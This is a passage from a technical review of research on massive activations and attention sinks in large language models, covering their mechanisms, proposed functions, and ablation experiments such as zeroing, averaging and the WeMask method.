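Long repetitions test this explanation. If a word occurs hundreds of times in a row, nearly all the value vectors being averaged are identical, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights. The Llama models encode position only in queries and keys, so position does not change the values. Later layers should therefore receive similar input for a token late in the run and for a first token. Yona and colleagues proved that the two become indistinguishable as the number of repetitions grows without limit, and found that the same neurons do respond to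 long runs. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some words, such as "dust", did not have this effect in LLaMA2-7B, so the explanation is incomplete.

Peng and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which another group blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became an attention sink. Making a token's vector longer did not turn it into one. Both tests suggest that these networks respond to attention output that isn't mixed with information from other tokens, and that the first position matters because a token there has no earlier tokens to attend to.

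Other models detect the first token in other ways. When Peng and colleagues removed the beginning-of-sequence marker from the input to Llama-3.1-8B, attention sinks at the first position became rarer only in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B, the proportion of heads with such a sink fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so later tokens often cannot attend to the first one. On this view, Mistral learned to react to the marker's own vector. That would also explain why Wang and colleagues saw no unusually long vectors at the first words of Mistral's input.

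An even simpler clue is available in GPT-2, which adds a separate learned vector for each position to the token's vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that model's sinks partly to what the first feed-forward block does with this position vector. For each component the paper identifies, models without it still develop sinks, so there is probably no single circuit common to all transformers.

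### Full stops and newlines

The explanation for the first token doesn't apply directly to delimiters such as full stops and newlines, because they have earlier tokens to attend to.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that delimiters attend mostly to themselves in many early heads because their vectors are unusually long after normalisation. Normalisation layers usually also multiply each channel by a learned scaling factor, and the starting vectors of delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the vector of these factors. Because a delimiter attends mostly to itself, its attention output contains little from other tokens, like that of a first token, and the same fixed map turns it towards s.

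Wang and colleagues found that delimiters do not need attention to produce a massive activation. They removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and ran each vocabulary item alone through the rest of the network. The vectors of the full stop, its Chinese counterpart, the newline and the beginning-of-sequence marker were among the five longest after layer 2. The starting vectors of these tokens must already be close enough to the trigger for the feed-forward blocks alone to amplify them.

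That experiment shows what can happen without attention, but attention must play a part in the intact model. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline in a text has massive activations. Every full stop starts with the same vector, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so only attention can make a later full stop differ from the first. Perhaps later ones attend to the earlier one, and what they receive from it turns their vectors away from the trigger. The two explanations are compatible if a delimiter's vector starts close to s and stays there because the delimiter attends mostly to itself.

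### Singular vectors and the emergence layer

Wang and colleagues describe the trigger in LLaMA2-7B using singular vectors instead. They approximated the feed-forward block of layer 2 with the matrix that best fits its behaviour, and computed that matrix's right singular vectors. The leading one is the input direction that the matrix stretches most. When they fed the right singular vectors one at a time to the actual block, only the leading one produced an output vector with a very large norm. Tokens in first position had a component of around 1.5 along this direction, and the same tokens in second position had a much smaller one.

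The same method, applied to the whole layer, predicted the direction of the large output to within about 6 degrees. Removing the component along the trigger direction just before the block made the long vectors disappear. The model's text also became random, so the trained network evidently depends on this step.

In both this account and the quadratic one, a single input direction triggers an output in a nearly fixed direction. However, doubling the input component doubles the output under a linear map and quadruples it under the quadratic form. The singular vectors are therefore a good guide to direction but a poor one to size. Their advantage is that they can be computed from the weights alone, without any text.

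*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also locates the jump in one layer, which it calls the massive emergence layer, but gives normalisation a larger role. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation just before the feed-forward block gives the first token a much longer vector than the others. Most of the extra length is in channels with large scaling factors, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it. This account differs from that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues partly because they absorb the scaling factors into the gate and up weights that follow, so their Uₖ includes what this paper attributes to normalisation.

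The 2026 analysis tested the two parts of layer 7 by removing each in turn. Without the normalisation, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers but faded in the deeper ones. The analysis concludes that the feed-forward block is the main source and that normalisation controls the size. Because large values still emerged without that block, other layers must also be able to produce them, at least temporarily. The idea of a single responsible layer does not explain this.

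The studies mostly agree on where the jump occurs. In Qwen3-8B, for example, layer 7 contains block 14, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the values appear. The studies differ on Llama-3.1-8B, where the emergence-layer analysis places the jump at layer 6, but Peng and colleagues found a long vector with a fixed direction after only two layers. The two studies may have applied different criteria, since the emergence-layer analysis also reports that the first token's vector in Llama 3.1 keeps growing after the layer it picked.

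### How training might build the amplifier

These accounts explain how a finished model produces the large values, but not why training leads to them. Wang and colleagues examined Pythia models saved at different stages of training. After 5,000 of 143,000 steps, first tokens and full stops already had much longer vectors than other tokens, and the direction of these vectors became steadier as training went on. The researchers found no such vectors in BERT and two related models, in which every token can attend to the whole text. This fits the explanation based on the first token's isolation, although BERT was also trained on a different task.

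Peng and colleagues offer a reason why a large vector, once it exists, would persist. Suppose a training step changes a vector h by a small amount δ. After normalisation, the part of δ that points along h has no effect, and the rest changes the result by about

√d · δ⊥ / ‖h‖

where δ⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to h. A vector ten times as long therefore turns only a tenth as far for the same change. If later layers come to rely on a fixed direction at the first token, a very long vector keeps that direction steady while the rest of the network is still changing. This would favour large values after they appear, but it does not explain what starts their growth. Mao and colleagues likewise leave open why training makes one particular channel the trigger.

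## What do massive activations do for the model?

Massive activations turn one or two tokens into a nearly fixed vector that many attention heads can use as a constant. These heads place much of their attention weight on it, which adds nearly the same quantity to every token and leaves less weight for the rest of the text. Researchers mostly agree on these steps but disagree about why training would favour them.

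### What normalisation leaves of a spike token

Each block receives a token's vector only after normalisation. In an invented example close to LLaMA2-7B, a spike token has 4,096 channels, with 2,600 in one, −1,500 in another and 0.2 in all the rest. The length of its vector is

‖h‖ = √(2,600² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.2²) ≈ 3,002

RMSNorm multiplies every channel by √4,096 / 3,002, or about 0.0213. The two large channels become about 55 and −32, and the others become about 0.004.

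The 4,094 ordinary channels hold nearly everything the model has computed about this particular token, and they now make up less than 0.002% of the vector's squared length. This content stays in the residual stream, but the blocks receive almost none of it until a late block cancels the large values.

Two spike tokens with unrelated content therefore give the next block almost the same normalised input. In this example, the cosine similarity between their normalised vectors would be above 0.9999. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured real spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B and found that their vectors differed before block 4 but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

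Normalisation also removes much of the variation in the large values. In the 100 texts that Sun, Chen and colleagues used, each of the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of about 5.5% of its average. The large channels mostly rise and fall together, in a nearly fixed ratio, and dividing by the vector's length cancels any change they share.

### From a fixed vector to an attention sink

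An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalised vector by a matrix of weights. Only two channels of the example token are large enough to matter, so its key is approximately

k ≈ 55a − 32b

where a and b are the lists of key weights that the head applies to those two channels. Neither list depends on the text, so the key is nearly the same every time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions, although a head in LLaMA2-7B has 128.

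Training can then shape a head's queries to match this fixed key. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that, from layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, many attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for spike tokens were slightly positive. Softmax turns this gap into a large difference in weight. If a spike token has a score of 1 and 99 other tokens each have a score of −5, the spike token receives 80% of the attention. Heads whose queries match ordinary keys and the fixed key equally well do not form a sink.

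The two phenomena appear in an order that fits this explanation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layer where the first token's largest value jumps with the layer where attention to that token jumps. The value jumped two layers before attention did in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Order alone does not establish cause, and when the study held the large channels at fixed values, the causal direction depended on the architecture.

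Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B adds to the beginning-of-sequence token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as those of other tokens, and the proportion of attention heads with a sink there fell to zero, from the usual 85% to 100% in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the block's output causes the sinks in this model, although the experiment removed the block's whole contribution to the token, not just the massive activations. The study also reports exceptions in which sinks persisted.

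Massive activations can produce attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them, as they did in models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with different normalisation.

### The implicit bias term

The spike token's value vector is nearly fixed for the same reason as its key. To isolate its effect, Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output at token k into two sums:

Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ = Σ_{i in C} pᵢvᵢ + Σ_{i not in C} pᵢvᵢ

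Here C is the set of spike tokens, vᵢ is the value vector of token i, and pᵢ is the weight that token k gives it. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly identical at every token in LLaMA2-7B. It was also very similar across four other short texts within each of the three layers examined (3, 15 and 30).

Because this sum is nearly constant, Sun, Chen and colleagues call it an implicit bias term, which the model builds from a token in the text. Replacing the massive activations with their averages barely changes the model's predictions, which also fits this account.

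The first sum varies with the attention weights in it. If a head gives a spike token 95% of its attention at one position and 40% at another, the amount that token contributes falls by more than half. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared texts that produced strong and weak sinks in Pythia-410M, and sink strength differed mainly in the middle and last layers. The heads in those layers therefore respond to the text, even though the vector they attend to does not change with it. This makes "bias term" a better description of the value vector than of the head's whole output.

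*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of the work by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, similarly describes massive activations as providing a constant that persists across layers, and sinks as adjusting the output of individual heads.

### Why a head needs a harmless target

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If it spread its weight over ordinary tokens, it would add an average of their content to the residual stream. If it instead attends to a token with a fixed value vector, it adds only a constant or, if that vector is short, almost nothing.

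*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma-7B that works this way. The head responds to apostrophes, and when there is none, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. That token's value vector has a small norm, so the head then contributes very little.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require such a target. In the task it uses, a sequence has a start token, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. The model must output the average content of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

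The proof for a single attention layer works by contradiction. Suppose the layer gives substantial weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The output can be close to zero only if the value matrix erases that token's content. But the layer uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it must pass the content on. The weight must therefore go to the start token, which has no random content to erase. As the model's worst error approaches zero, the start token's share approaches 100% at every non-trigger position, with probability arbitrarily close to one.

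The guarantee is weaker for models with several attention layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that the requirement disappears with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't make the weights add up to one. A head can then output zero by giving every token a weight of zero.

This is strong evidence that softmax creates a need for sinks, at least for this kind of task, but it does not explain why the sink token should have massive activations. In the proof, the start token has no large values, only a 1 in one marker channel and zeros in the rest. The proof also covers only attention layers, not the feed-forward blocks that produce massive activations in most real models.

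A harmless target for attention could add nothing or add a useful constant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide some evidence about which it is. Each of their attention heads has an extra learned score in the softmax with no value vector attached, so weight on that score adds nothing to the head's output. This lets a head contribute little without using a sink token, yet the models still have massive activations and sinks at the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the models still use the first token to supply a constant. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a version in which the extra score also had a learned value vector.

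### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention block replaces part of a token's information with a weighted average of information from other tokens. If every layer did this strongly, the tokens' vectors would become more and more alike, and the model would lose the differences it needs for prediction.

Their mathematical argument bounds how much a change to one token can affect another. The change can travel along many paths through the layers, and each time it moves between tokens, its effect is multiplied by an attention weight. If a path moves between tokens three times with a weight of 0.1 each time, the effect is multiplied by 0.001. If a sink then takes 90% of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, each weight becomes 0.01 and the multiplier falls to 0.000001. The residual connection still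 carries each token's own vector forward, so the token keeps its information while receiving less from others.

Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma-7B by changing one word and found that the effect spread more widely when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. They also found that sinks were more common in small models when these were trained on longer texts, and in the larger models of the Llama 3.1 family. Both trends fit the account, since information has more opportunities to mix in longer texts and deeper networks.

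The main doubt is about the word-change experiment. Gemma-7B was trained with the beginning-of-sequence token, and Owen and colleagues found that without it the model loses its massive activations and predicts much worse. A model damaged this way might spread changes more widely for reasons unrelated to sinks. Leaving the token in place and reducing only the attention it receives would be a cleaner test. The trends with text length and model size are correlations, and larger Llama models differ from smaller ones in width as well as depth.

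*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that massive activations limit a side effect of attention sinks. Sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, but if most tokens attend to the first word, that word's content could spread through the whole text. When the first word has massive activations, normalisation removes almost all of its content before attention uses it, which limits the spread.

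The paper supports this with an experiment that suppressed massive activations completely. Attention sinks came back when the researchers also removed the sink token's value vector. This makes sense if a token can safely receive a lot of attention only when it adds no content of its own. That condition also explains why models can have sinks without massive activations, if something else makes the value vector harmless. The experiment is better evidence for how sinks and massive activations are related than for the claim that over-mixing would otherwise harm the model.

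### Compressing the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that massive activations also compress the model's representation of a text. They put the vectors of all its tokens into a matrix, with one row per token, and compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share of direction j is pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ², and the entropy of these shares is

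H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

A low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the matrix. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of all the others. They prove that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. The largest direction therefore has a share of at least M / (M + R).

In the example from the start of this section, M is about 9 million. If the text has 999 other tokens and each of their channels has a magnitude of 0.2, R is about 164,000. One direction then accounts for at least 98% of the matrix, and the entropy is at most about 0.3 bits, out of a possible 10.

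Measurements in six models agree with the theorem. Changes in the length of the first token's vector from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution in Llama-3-8B, entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors worked best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, where compression is strongest, while next-word predictions kept improving until the last layer. The researchers suggest that compression keeps the general meaning of a text, which is enough for classification, and that the last layers restore the details needed to choose a word.

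But the matrix includes the spike token, and one very long row lowers the entropy by construction, a point made in the paper's appendix. The other 999 vectors in the example could all be perpendicular to one another, with no compression among them, and the entropy would still be about 0.3 bits. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has compressed the words that carry meaning.

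Measuring entropy without the spike token's row would address this directly. The classifier results do not settle the question, because middle layers could suit classification for other reasons. Repeating the classifier tests after removing the massive activations would show whether those activations are connected to the middle layers' performance.

### Favouring nearby tokens

Sun, Canziani and colleagues observe that heads with sinks give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens. They argue that the sink lets a head ignore distant text when that text does not help with prediction.

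A sink cannot produce this preference alone, because it reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same factor. Suppose 10 nearby tokens each have a score of 2 and 4,000 distant tokens each have a score of −4. Each group receives about half the attention. Adding a sink with a score of 5 reduces each group's share to about a quarter, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. The preference for nearby tokens must come from the scores, while the sink controls how much the head adds in total.

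Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models develop attention sinks mainly to make predictions from short contexts. The main evidence is an experiment in which the training loss excluded predictions at the first 1,024 positions of a text. Sinks appeared in only 13% of that model's heads, compared with 46% in the standard model.

However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured sinks on inputs of 64 tokens. The model trained only on later positions was never directly trained on its predictions at those early positions, so it may have had sinks further into a text that the measurement missed. The result is also hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding that longer training texts produce more sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the early positions and increased the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the share of heads with sinks hardly changed. Measuring both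 sets of models on long inputs with the same definition of a sink would help explain the disagreement.

The experiment is also some evidence against the idea that massive activations exist only to create sinks. In the model where sinks fell to 13%, the largest activation was 38,470, about ten times as large as in the standard model.

### Effects outside attention

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a benefit that doesn't depend on attention. A neuron with input weights w and bias b changes its behaviour where w·x + b = 0, and the distance of an input x from that boundary is

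|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If one channel of x is very large and w gives it enough weight, x is far from the boundary. A small change to the input is then unlikely to move x across it, which could make the network's output more stable.

Normalisation limits this effect in most language models, because afterwards no channel can exceed √d, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 channels. In the earlier example, making both large values ten times larger would leave them at about 55 and −32 after normalisation, so the increase would give almost no additional protection. The effect would also apply directly only to tokens that have a large value, and very few tokens in the Llama models do.

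Vemula mentions another account, in which massive activations regulate the signals that adjust the weights during training.

### In what sense this is efficient

Concentrating a constant in a few numbers is efficient because many parts of the network can use it. In LLaMA2-7B, 29 attention blocks lie between the block that adds the large values and the one that cancels them. Each has 32 heads, so 928 heads receive nearly the same vector. Each head applies its own key and value weights to that vector, so it gets a different constant from the same two channels.

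The choice of token also limits how much information the model loses. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that the first token is the only one that every later token can attend to in every text. Full stops and newlines carry little meaning. Massive activations appear only after the first few layers, by which point attention may already have passed the token's meaning on to other positions.

Massive activations save very few parameters, however. Giving each of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads its own learned key and value would add 2 × 128 parameters per head, or 262,144 in total, which is about 0.004% of the model. If training produces massive activations because they are efficient, the advantage is more likely that a transformer can easily learn them with the parts it already has.

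The need for a constant also doesn't explain why the activations are so large. If every other channel held 0.2, a single value of 128 would be enough to reduce the token's own content to 1% of the vector's squared length, but the largest value in LLaMA2-7B is about 20 times as large. Extra size may keep the vector steady as later blocks add to it, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that much larger activations did not produce more sinks. One model they trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, had activations above 12,000 but fewer sinks than the standard model.

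None of these studies measures how much a model loses by hiding the first token's content through most of its layers. The loss may be negligible when the first token is a beginning-of-sequence marker, but not when it is a name or a number that matters later. They also don't show whether a model learns this arrangement faster than it would learn to use an explicit constant. In the small GPT-2 models of Sun, Chen and colleagues, the versions with and without an explicit constant ended training with the same performance.

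## What happens when a massive activation is set to zero or to its average?

Setting massive activations to zero ruins some language models and barely affects others, while setting them to their averages does almost no harm in any model tested. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the two interventions in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They changed the values once, in the output of the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model, layer 4 in the 13B model), and let the rest of the network run as usual. Later blocks add little to these channels, so the new value stays in the residual stream and can affect the rest of the network.

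The averages came from 100 passages of an open collection of training text. The table gives perplexity on three kinds of text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Massive activations | Wikipedia | Web pages | Books | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
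| LLaMA2-7B | Average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would average about 40%. Both models scored slightly below this level with the activations set to zero.

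The infinite perplexities probably come from rounding. The loss becomes infinite if the computer rounds the probability of even one correct token to zero. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B, they measured a very high but finite perplexity.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. This rules out the idea that changing any four numbers would break the model. But a median activation in LLaMA2-7B is only about 0.2, so the control made a far smaller change than the main experiment.

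### Separating the constant from the variation

The three conditions make it possible to split the damage from zeroing into two parts. If L is the average loss per token, then

L(zero) − L(original) = [L(zero) − L(average)] + [L(average) − L(original)]

The first bracket is the increase in loss from removing the constant, and the second is the increase from removing the variation around it. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats.

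For LLaMA2-13B on Wikipedia text, setting the massive activations to zero raises perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729 and loss from 1.59 to 8.65 nats per token, an increase of about 7.1. Setting them to their average leaves perplexity the same to two decimal places, so the loss changes by at most about 0.002 nats. More than 99.9% of the loss increase from zeroing therefore comes from removing the average value rather than the variation around it. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest loss increase from removing the variation was also about 0.002 nats, on books.

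The equation holds for any three numbers, so it is only a way to divide up the total effect. The split also depends on the order of the two steps. Subtracting the average first, while keeping the variation, might change the size of each effect, because a neural network's output does not change in proportion to its activations.

Setting massive activations to their average barely affects the model's performance, but how much this result shows depends on how the text begins. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same beginning-of-sequence marker, that token's vector is always the same, and replacing it with its average changes nothing. The model's design then already guarantees that massive activations at the first token carry no information about the text.

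Replacing a massive activation with its average is a real test only when the first token varies, or when later tokens such as full stops also have massive activations. According to Owen and colleagues, the 2024 experiments left out the start-of-sequence marker by default, so the first token varied and the result is evidence about the model. Owen and colleagues ran their own tests with and without the marker. They averaged the activations at first tokens and later tokens separately because they differ greatly in size.

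Without the marker, replacing massive activations with their averages was still harmless in most models. The clearest exceptions were Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-3-12B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.35 with the original values, 14.91 with averages and 15.87 with zeros. Zeroing raised the loss by 0.10 nats, and removing the variation accounted for 0.04 of that, or nearly 40%. In Gemma-3-4B, zeroing raised the loss by 3.45 nats, and removing the variation accounted for 0.06. These results show that a massive activation can meet the size thresholds without being perfectly constant, but the figures may not reflect normal use, because both models predict text worse without the marker.

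A result from Su and colleagues seems to contradict the 2024 finding because they used a different mean. In hybrid models, which combine full and linear attention, they replaced each of the first token's four largest values with that channel's average over all tokens in the prompt. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks, which require finding a fact in a text, fell from 28.9% to 21.9% in a model with about 340 million parameters and from 47.1% to 21.9% in one with 1.3 billion. Most tokens have ordinary values in these channels, and in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single value of 2,000 raises the average by only 2. This replacement therefore removes the spike almost as thoroughly as zeroing does.

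Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between zeros and averages in CLIP, an image model. They also tested versions of DINOv2 that have four registers, which are extra learned tokens added to every image. In the largest version, the massive activations occur in only one register. They replaced every channel of all four registers with its average over 10,000 images, at every layer. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. This is a much larger intervention than fixing two or four numbers, so these models can classify images almost equally well when the registers carry no information about the image.

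### What zeroing does to the next block

Zeroing removes a constant and also rescales the other channels, because the next block receives the vector only after normalisation. In the earlier example, a spike token had 2,600 in one channel, −1,500 in another and 0.2 in each of the remaining 4,094. RMSNorm turned these into about 55, −32 and 0.004.

Setting the two large values to zero reduces the vector's length from about 3,002 to 12.8. RMSNorm then multiplies by a larger factor, so each of the other channels comes out at 1.0 instead of 0.004, about 235 times as large. The next block receives a vector of the usual length that points in a completely different direction. This vector contains only the token's own content, which normalisation had previously made very small, and the block never received such an input from this token in training.

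Replacing the values with their averages has almost no effect at this point, because normalisation cancels any change that the two values share. If both are 5.5% above average in one text, replacing them leaves their normalised values at about 55 and −32 and changes the other normalised values only from 0.0040 to 0.0043.

The collapse after zeroing could therefore come from losing the constant, which many attention heads use as a sink, from the sudden growth of the other channels in the vector, or from both. To try to separate these causes, Su and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest values at the input to every full-attention layer in the same two hybrid models. In a second run, they also made normalisation divide by the number it had computed before the zeroing, so that the other channels did not grow. The table gives average accuracy on the four retrieval tasks.

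| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed | Zeroed, original divisor kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Keeping the divisor recovered 44% of the lost accuracy in the smaller model but made the larger one worse, so the growth of the other channels doesn't fully explain the loss. The second run isn't a clean comparison, though. In the two-spike example, keeping the divisor would give the next block a vector of length 0.27 instead of 64, which is also unlike any input it received in training.

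The damage was also uneven across tasks. When Su and colleagues zeroed the same kind of values in six hybrid models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. On the hardest of three tests that hide a piece of information in a long text, it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.6 to 20.1, a serious loss but far smaller than the collapse in the Llama models. Testing only perplexity or only common-sense questions would have missed most of the harm.

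The damage also did not grow steadily with the number of values removed. In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, zeroing two values per full-attention layer reduced the ten-task average only from 62.5% to 61.1%, while zeroing four reduced it to 25.9%. In another, zeroing two reduced the average from 63.6% to 44.7%, while zeroing four reduced it only to 49.6%. The effect of removing several massive activations is therefore not the sum of the effects of removing each one, perhaps because the large values that remain after a partial deletion dominate the normalised vector and give attention heads a misleading key.

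### Differences between models

Owen and colleagues extended the 2024 experiment to the 17 models in their survey that had massive activations. The table shows some of their results, measured as perplexity on Wikipedia text that began with the marker.

| Model | Original | Zeroed | Added loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 15.5 |
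| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.3 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 |

Six of the 17 models collapsed: the first four in the table and two Llama 3.2 models. Three had moderate damage, with perplexity rising by a factor of 10 to 25, and the other eight had little or none. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is a few hundred thousand at most. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B had far higher perplexities, so they must have assigned extremely low probabilities to many of the correct tokens.

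The small effects partly depend on which text the researchers used. Zeroing raised the perplexity of Falcon-2-11B by about 8% on Wikipedia text but by 20% on books. The result for Phi-2, one of the models that seemed unaffected, is weak evidence because the model already predicted the test text poorly. Its perplexity before any change was 64, about twice that of the much smaller GPT-2, probably because the test passages were longer than Phi-2 was built to handle.

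Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Size doesn't predict it, since zeroing raised perplexity about 25-fold in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model but had little effect in the 1-billion and 12-billion versions. The design of the feed-forward block is a better but still weak predictor. All six models that collapsed have gated blocks, but so do six that did not. None of the five models with ungated blocks collapsed, although Falcon-7B had moderate damage.

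The researchers noticed a weak tendency for collapse to be more common in models whose massive activations rise quickly in the first few layers, stay almost constant and fall quickly at the end, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-7B the rise and fall are slightly more gradual, and in Falcon-2-11B the values increase in several steps through the middle layers. Gemma-7B is an exception, because it collapsed even though its values have an extra peak in the last layer.

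This pattern may come partly from the experiment itself, because the researchers zeroed the values only where they first appeared. In a model where one block writes nearly the whole value, that removes it permanently. In Falcon-2-11B, later blocks add to the value again, so they may restore it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, which build up massive activations in more than one stage. Blocking one stage reduced the compression that these activations cause, and blocking every stage eliminated it.

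If so, some of the eight models that seemed not to need their massive activations may never have lost them. Measuring the largest activation in later layers after the change would show whether the massive activations came back. Zeroing them at every layer would be a stronger test of whether the model can work without them. This doubt does not apply to the models that collapsed, so the evidence that some models depend on massive activations is stronger than the evidence that others do not.

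### Weakening the spike token

Zeroing and averaging test whether a model needs its massive activations, but a model might also work better if they had slightly less influence. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that a spike token's nearly fixed vector makes attention too rigid, and proposes WeMask to make it less so.

WeMask picks the channels with the largest learned scaling factors in the normalisation before each attention block. It sets those channels to zero in the first token's input to attention, starting where massive activations emerge. The mask rate is the proportion of channels it sets to zero. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning (further training) on a smaller dataset of instruction-following examples. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

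| Mask rate | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43% | – |
| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 50% | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 62.24% |

The gains are small. On PIQA, for example, a 10% mask raised accuracy from 80.30% to 80.69%, or about seven more correct answers out of 1,838. Gains on some other tests were larger. With a 70% mask, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 20.3% to 22.1%, and the score on a test of whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests rose from 66.2% to 74.0%. For these tests, the researchers applied the mask at only one layer.

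The low mathematics scores are partly due to a 128-token limit on each answer, so the mask could have raised them just by making answers shorter. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 17.7% on a science test where guessing would give about 25%. This suggests that the scores depend partly on whether an answer has the expected format.

The improvement also did not appear in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy on all five tests, from an average of 64.2% to 63.9%. Fine-tuning with the mask gave an average of 64.6%, with gains on three tests and losses on two. In Qwen3-8B, the average rose slightly with either approach.

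The 100% mask gives more useful evidence about dependence. It replaces the first token's entire input to attention with zeros in every later layer, so the token's key and value are also zero. Other tokens can still attend to it, but it adds nothing to a head's output. The finished model collapsed under this mask, but a model fine-tuned with the mask averaged 62.24%, only about two points below the unmasked one. The existing weights therefore relied heavily on the first token, but a short period of further training can remove most of that reliance. The mask acts only on attention and leaves the large values in the residual stream, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning can make up for losing the massive activations themselves.

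WeMask also probably doesn't weaken the massive activations directly. When the researchers instead masked the channels with the largest activations, accuracy on a science test fell from 86.7% to 29.1%. WeMask could remove 70% of all channels without such a large drop, so it probably spares most of the channels with massive activations, which would mean those channels have relatively small scaling factors. If so, the gains come from removing other parts of the first token's vector and provide little evidence about whether massive activations are harmful.

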